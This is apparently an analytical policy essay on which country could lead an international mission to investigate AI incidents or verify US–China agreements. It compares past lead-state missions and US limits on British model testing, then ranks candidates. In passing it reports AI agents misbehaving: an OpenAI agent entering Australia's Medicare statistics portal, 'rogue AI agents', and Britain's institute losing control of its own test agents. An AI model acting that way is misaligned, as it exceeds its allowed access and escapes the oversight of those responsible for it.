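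Lead states stayed in the role when they could do the core of the work themselves. Australia supplied half the troops in East Timor, the Netherlands already had an air-crash investigation board, and Denmark had suitable ships. Norway's mission needed only a few dozen monitors, but it still suffered badly when three partner countries withdrew. Kenya and Canada, by contrast, depended on other governments for money, transport or equipment.

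States sometimes agreed to lead without a strong national stake. Norway and Denmark had little at risk in Sri Lanka and Syria, but neither had to send soldiers into a fight, and both could afford the job. Australia and the Netherlands faced much longer or costlier commitments and had much stronger reasons to accept them. This suggests that a state with modest motives could agree to lead a low-risk technical mission, such as a small AI investigation, but not a dangerous or open-ended one.

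Consent mattered most when it came from whoever controlled the place where the evidence was. The Dutch investigators had Ukraine's permission but still waited months to recover wreckage from separatist territory. In Syria, the government controlled both the chemicals and the port they were shipped from, so its reluctant consent was enough.

### How the explanations hold up

National interest explains well why Australia, the Netherlands, Lithuania and the United States agreed to lead, but it is a poor explanation for Norway, Denmark, Canada and Kenya. If reputation and favours from the United States also count as interests, the explanation fits almost any decision and predicts very little.

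The Dutch case is good evidence for Coleman's argument. The Netherlands sought a Security Council resolution on MH17 even though Ukraine had already delegated the investigation to it. Bellamy and Williams describe a similar case in *Who's Keeping the Peace?* (2005). The United States sent marines to the Dominican Republic in 1965. It pressed for the Organization of American States to take the mission under its authority only after it was criticized. American troops were already in the country, so they did not need that authority to enter.

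The same article includes cases that don't fit the theory well. In 2003 Australia led a mission to the Solomon Islands with the host government's consent but chose not to ask the Security Council. It argued that it had the political authority to act and could run a more effective operation than the UN. It did have the support of the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation. NATO also bypassed the Council over Kosovo in 1999, and the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, argued that an alliance of democracies was a more legitimate voice on the use of force. These cases suggest that lead states want approval but will seek it from whichever body they expect to grant it. An AI lead state that expected a veto might go to the G20 or a group of allies instead.

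Henke's account explains why East Timor attracted 22 countries. Haiti partly supports it, because American money and favours helped persuade Kenya to lead but did not bring in enough other countries. Zaire is harder to explain, because Canada had excellent diplomatic ties and early promises from powerful allies, yet no other country joined. Australia and Canada were both middle powers allied to the United States, and they asked for help only three years apart. Apart from how quickly the Zaire crisis changed, the most likely reason for the different outcomes is that Australia was ready to send thousands of its own troops. Its partners knew the operation would probably go ahead without them, while Canada's partners could wait to see whether there would be an operation at all.

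### The missions nobody led

Missions that never found a leader leave few records, so comparisons like this one overstate how often missions find a leader. Even scholars can overlook such cases. Coleman describes East Timor as the first time the UN authorised a middle power to lead a coalition for peace enforcement, but the Security Council had authorised Canada to use force in Zaire three years earlier. Coleman may be excluding the Zaire mission because its purpose was humanitarian.

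Hennessy records one of these missing cases. In 1995 the UN Secretary-General asked Canada to consider sending a force to secure the same refugee camps in Zaire. Canada declined because African governments did not support the plan, and no UN force went. Hennessy thinks such a force would probably have prevented the 1996 crisis. Haiti waited almost ten months for an offer while the United States, Canada and Brazil held back. Norway and Albania refused to destroy Syrian chemicals at home.

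The known reasons for these refusals were overstretched forces, local opposition, bad memories of earlier interventions and hazards that voters would not accept. None of the governments seems to have refused mainly because of the mandate's wording. This suggests that governments looking for a state to lead an AI mission should settle costs, staff and legal liability at least as early as the mandate's text. However, nobody has counted all the failed requests, so there is no sound way to estimate the odds of finding a lead state.

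### Washington and Britain's testers

The evidence an AI mission needs is usually on a developer's servers, and the developer's home government can decide who sees it, as Britain found out in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with the companies. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported working with the two institutes, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

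The American government began to restrict foreign access the following summer. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other partner. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access for its own foreign employees. The company cut off every customer because it was difficult to separate out the foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

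Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but AISI did not get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official who said this was the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so either the policy was new or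 officials applied it unevenly.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes this as the reversal of a ban after lobbying by Narayan. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so the extent of the loss is uncertain. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

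Britain is a close American ally with a signed testing agreement and the best-funded institute of its kind, yet it still had to lobby for access. An investigation would need far more than a model to test, including logs, internal messages and interviews with engineers. Any prospective lead state should therefore get, before an emergency, a written American commitment not to stop companies from cooperating. For Chinese models, it would need the same from Beijing. An openly released model poses less of a problem because investigators can download a copy, although they would still need the logs of whoever ran it.

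The European Union could also gain access to models through its AI Act. RUSI explains that the Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. A company that refused would put its European business at risk. But if the US government forbade the company to share a model with foreigners, the company would have to break either American or European law. The American order of June suggests that the US government could act faster than the EU.

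### An order of possible leaders

The ranking below is a judgement, and the middle places could easily change. For incident response, staff, money and access to models matter most, because an emergency leaves no time to acquire them. For verification between the United States and China, acceptability to both countries matters most, because a mission with months to prepare can hire or borrow specialists but can't easily change whom the two countries trust.

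| Possible lead | Incident response | US–China verification | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 | Needs American permission to reach the evidence |
| Australia | 2 | 5 | Small institute and close US alliance |
| France | 3 | 3 | Has its own frontier developer |
| Singapore | 4 | 1 | Few specialists and no offer to lead |
| Japan | 5 | 6 | Tense relations with China |
| Norway and Finland | 6 | 2 | No large testing institute |
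| United States or China | 7 | 7 | Neither would accept the other |

**The United Kingdom** has the strongest technical base among states that could plausibly lead others. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The government allotted it £240 million in 2025, and it spends about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. The October 2026 budget added £120 million. It also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit starts work, it could form the core of a multinational team, with much of its equipment and training already paid for.

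Britain has also come closest to volunteering. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers AISI's expertise to other countries but does not offer to command a mission. He wants Britain to be an "honest broker", and it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives it regular meetings with both Washington and Beijing. China attended Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023 and signed its declaration, but letting British inspectors into Chinese data centres would require much more trust. Britain would be an awkward investigator of a Google model because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AISI is also ruled out of at least one kind of inquiry because it lost control of its own test agents in July.

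**Australia** has a stronger motive to lead than most states because an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare statistics portal. It has a capable signals agency and commanded a large multinational force in East Timor. Its AI Safety Institute launched with about A$30 million and is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the British institute, the two agreed in May 2026 to share research and work together on how to evaluate AI. There is little sign that Australia regularly tests models before release. Its leaders signed the Finnish–Norwegian call but have not offered to lead a mission. Australia's intelligence ties with the United States might help it get evidence from American companies, but would make China less willing to let it in.

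In **France**, President Emmanuel Macron has been willing to organise international agreements on AI, most recently the Paris Call. China signed the closing statement of his February 2025 summit when the United States and Britain would not, which is some evidence that Beijing finds France easier to accept. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, brings together existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria, and doesn't have a large staff of its own. Inria has worked with AISI since 2024. France could also seek information through the EU's AI Office. But France is home to Mistral AI, so companies elsewhere would suspect it of helping a competitor. It may also support a mission without agreeing to lead it, as in 1996, when it put forward a resolution calling for a force in Zaire but refused to command it.

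**Singapore** is the state most likely to be acceptable to both the United States and China. It hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015, and Donald Trump's meeting with North Korea's Kim Jong Un in 2018. It has good relations with Washington, and its national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. Its AI safety institute has helped to run joint tests with other national institutes. But it is a small country with few people who could read an agent's logs, and it has no known right to see American or Chinese models before release. It signed the Finnish–Norwegian call but did not offer to lead. American officials would also ask about chip smuggling, because in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The most promising arrangement for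 US–China verification looks like a Singaporean head with borrowed specialists, chosen and paid as the UN's inspectors for Iraq eventually were.

**Japan** signed the Paris Call, launched the G7's work on common rules for AI developers in 2023 and founded its AI safety institute in 2024. The institute is smaller than Britain's and depends on voluntary cooperation from American companies. Japan's military alliance with the United States and its disputes with China make it an unlikely inspector of Chinese sites. It could be more useful as a funder, as it was in East Timor, and an AI investigation would cost far less than that mission.

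**Norway and Finland** organised the September call for control of frontier models, and both signed the Paris Call. Norway has also run a monitoring mission on a mandate from two hostile parties, and could pay for a new one. Because Norway is outside the EU, its monitors might be able to stay in China if European sanctions made EU inspectors unwelcome there. Neither country has a testing institute close to AISI's size or a known arrangement for early access to models, so they would have to borrow nearly all their technical staff. Both belong to NATO. China froze relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, which shows how quickly Norway could become unacceptable to China.

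**The United States or China** would have the easiest access to evidence at home. The main US testing agency is small, but the government can also draw on its intelligence agencies and has shown that it can restrict a company overnight. China's government has broad legal power over the country's developers. Neither state has offered to lead an international mission.

They rank last because other governments would doubt their findings, though either might contain an incident faster than anyone else. An American team could probably reach a hospital network in an allied country within days, and the US government could order an American developer to help. But if the team's report then cleared the developer, the allied country would want someone else to have seen the logs. Its invitation could require that a team from another country secure a copy of the evidence while American specialists stop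 the agent.
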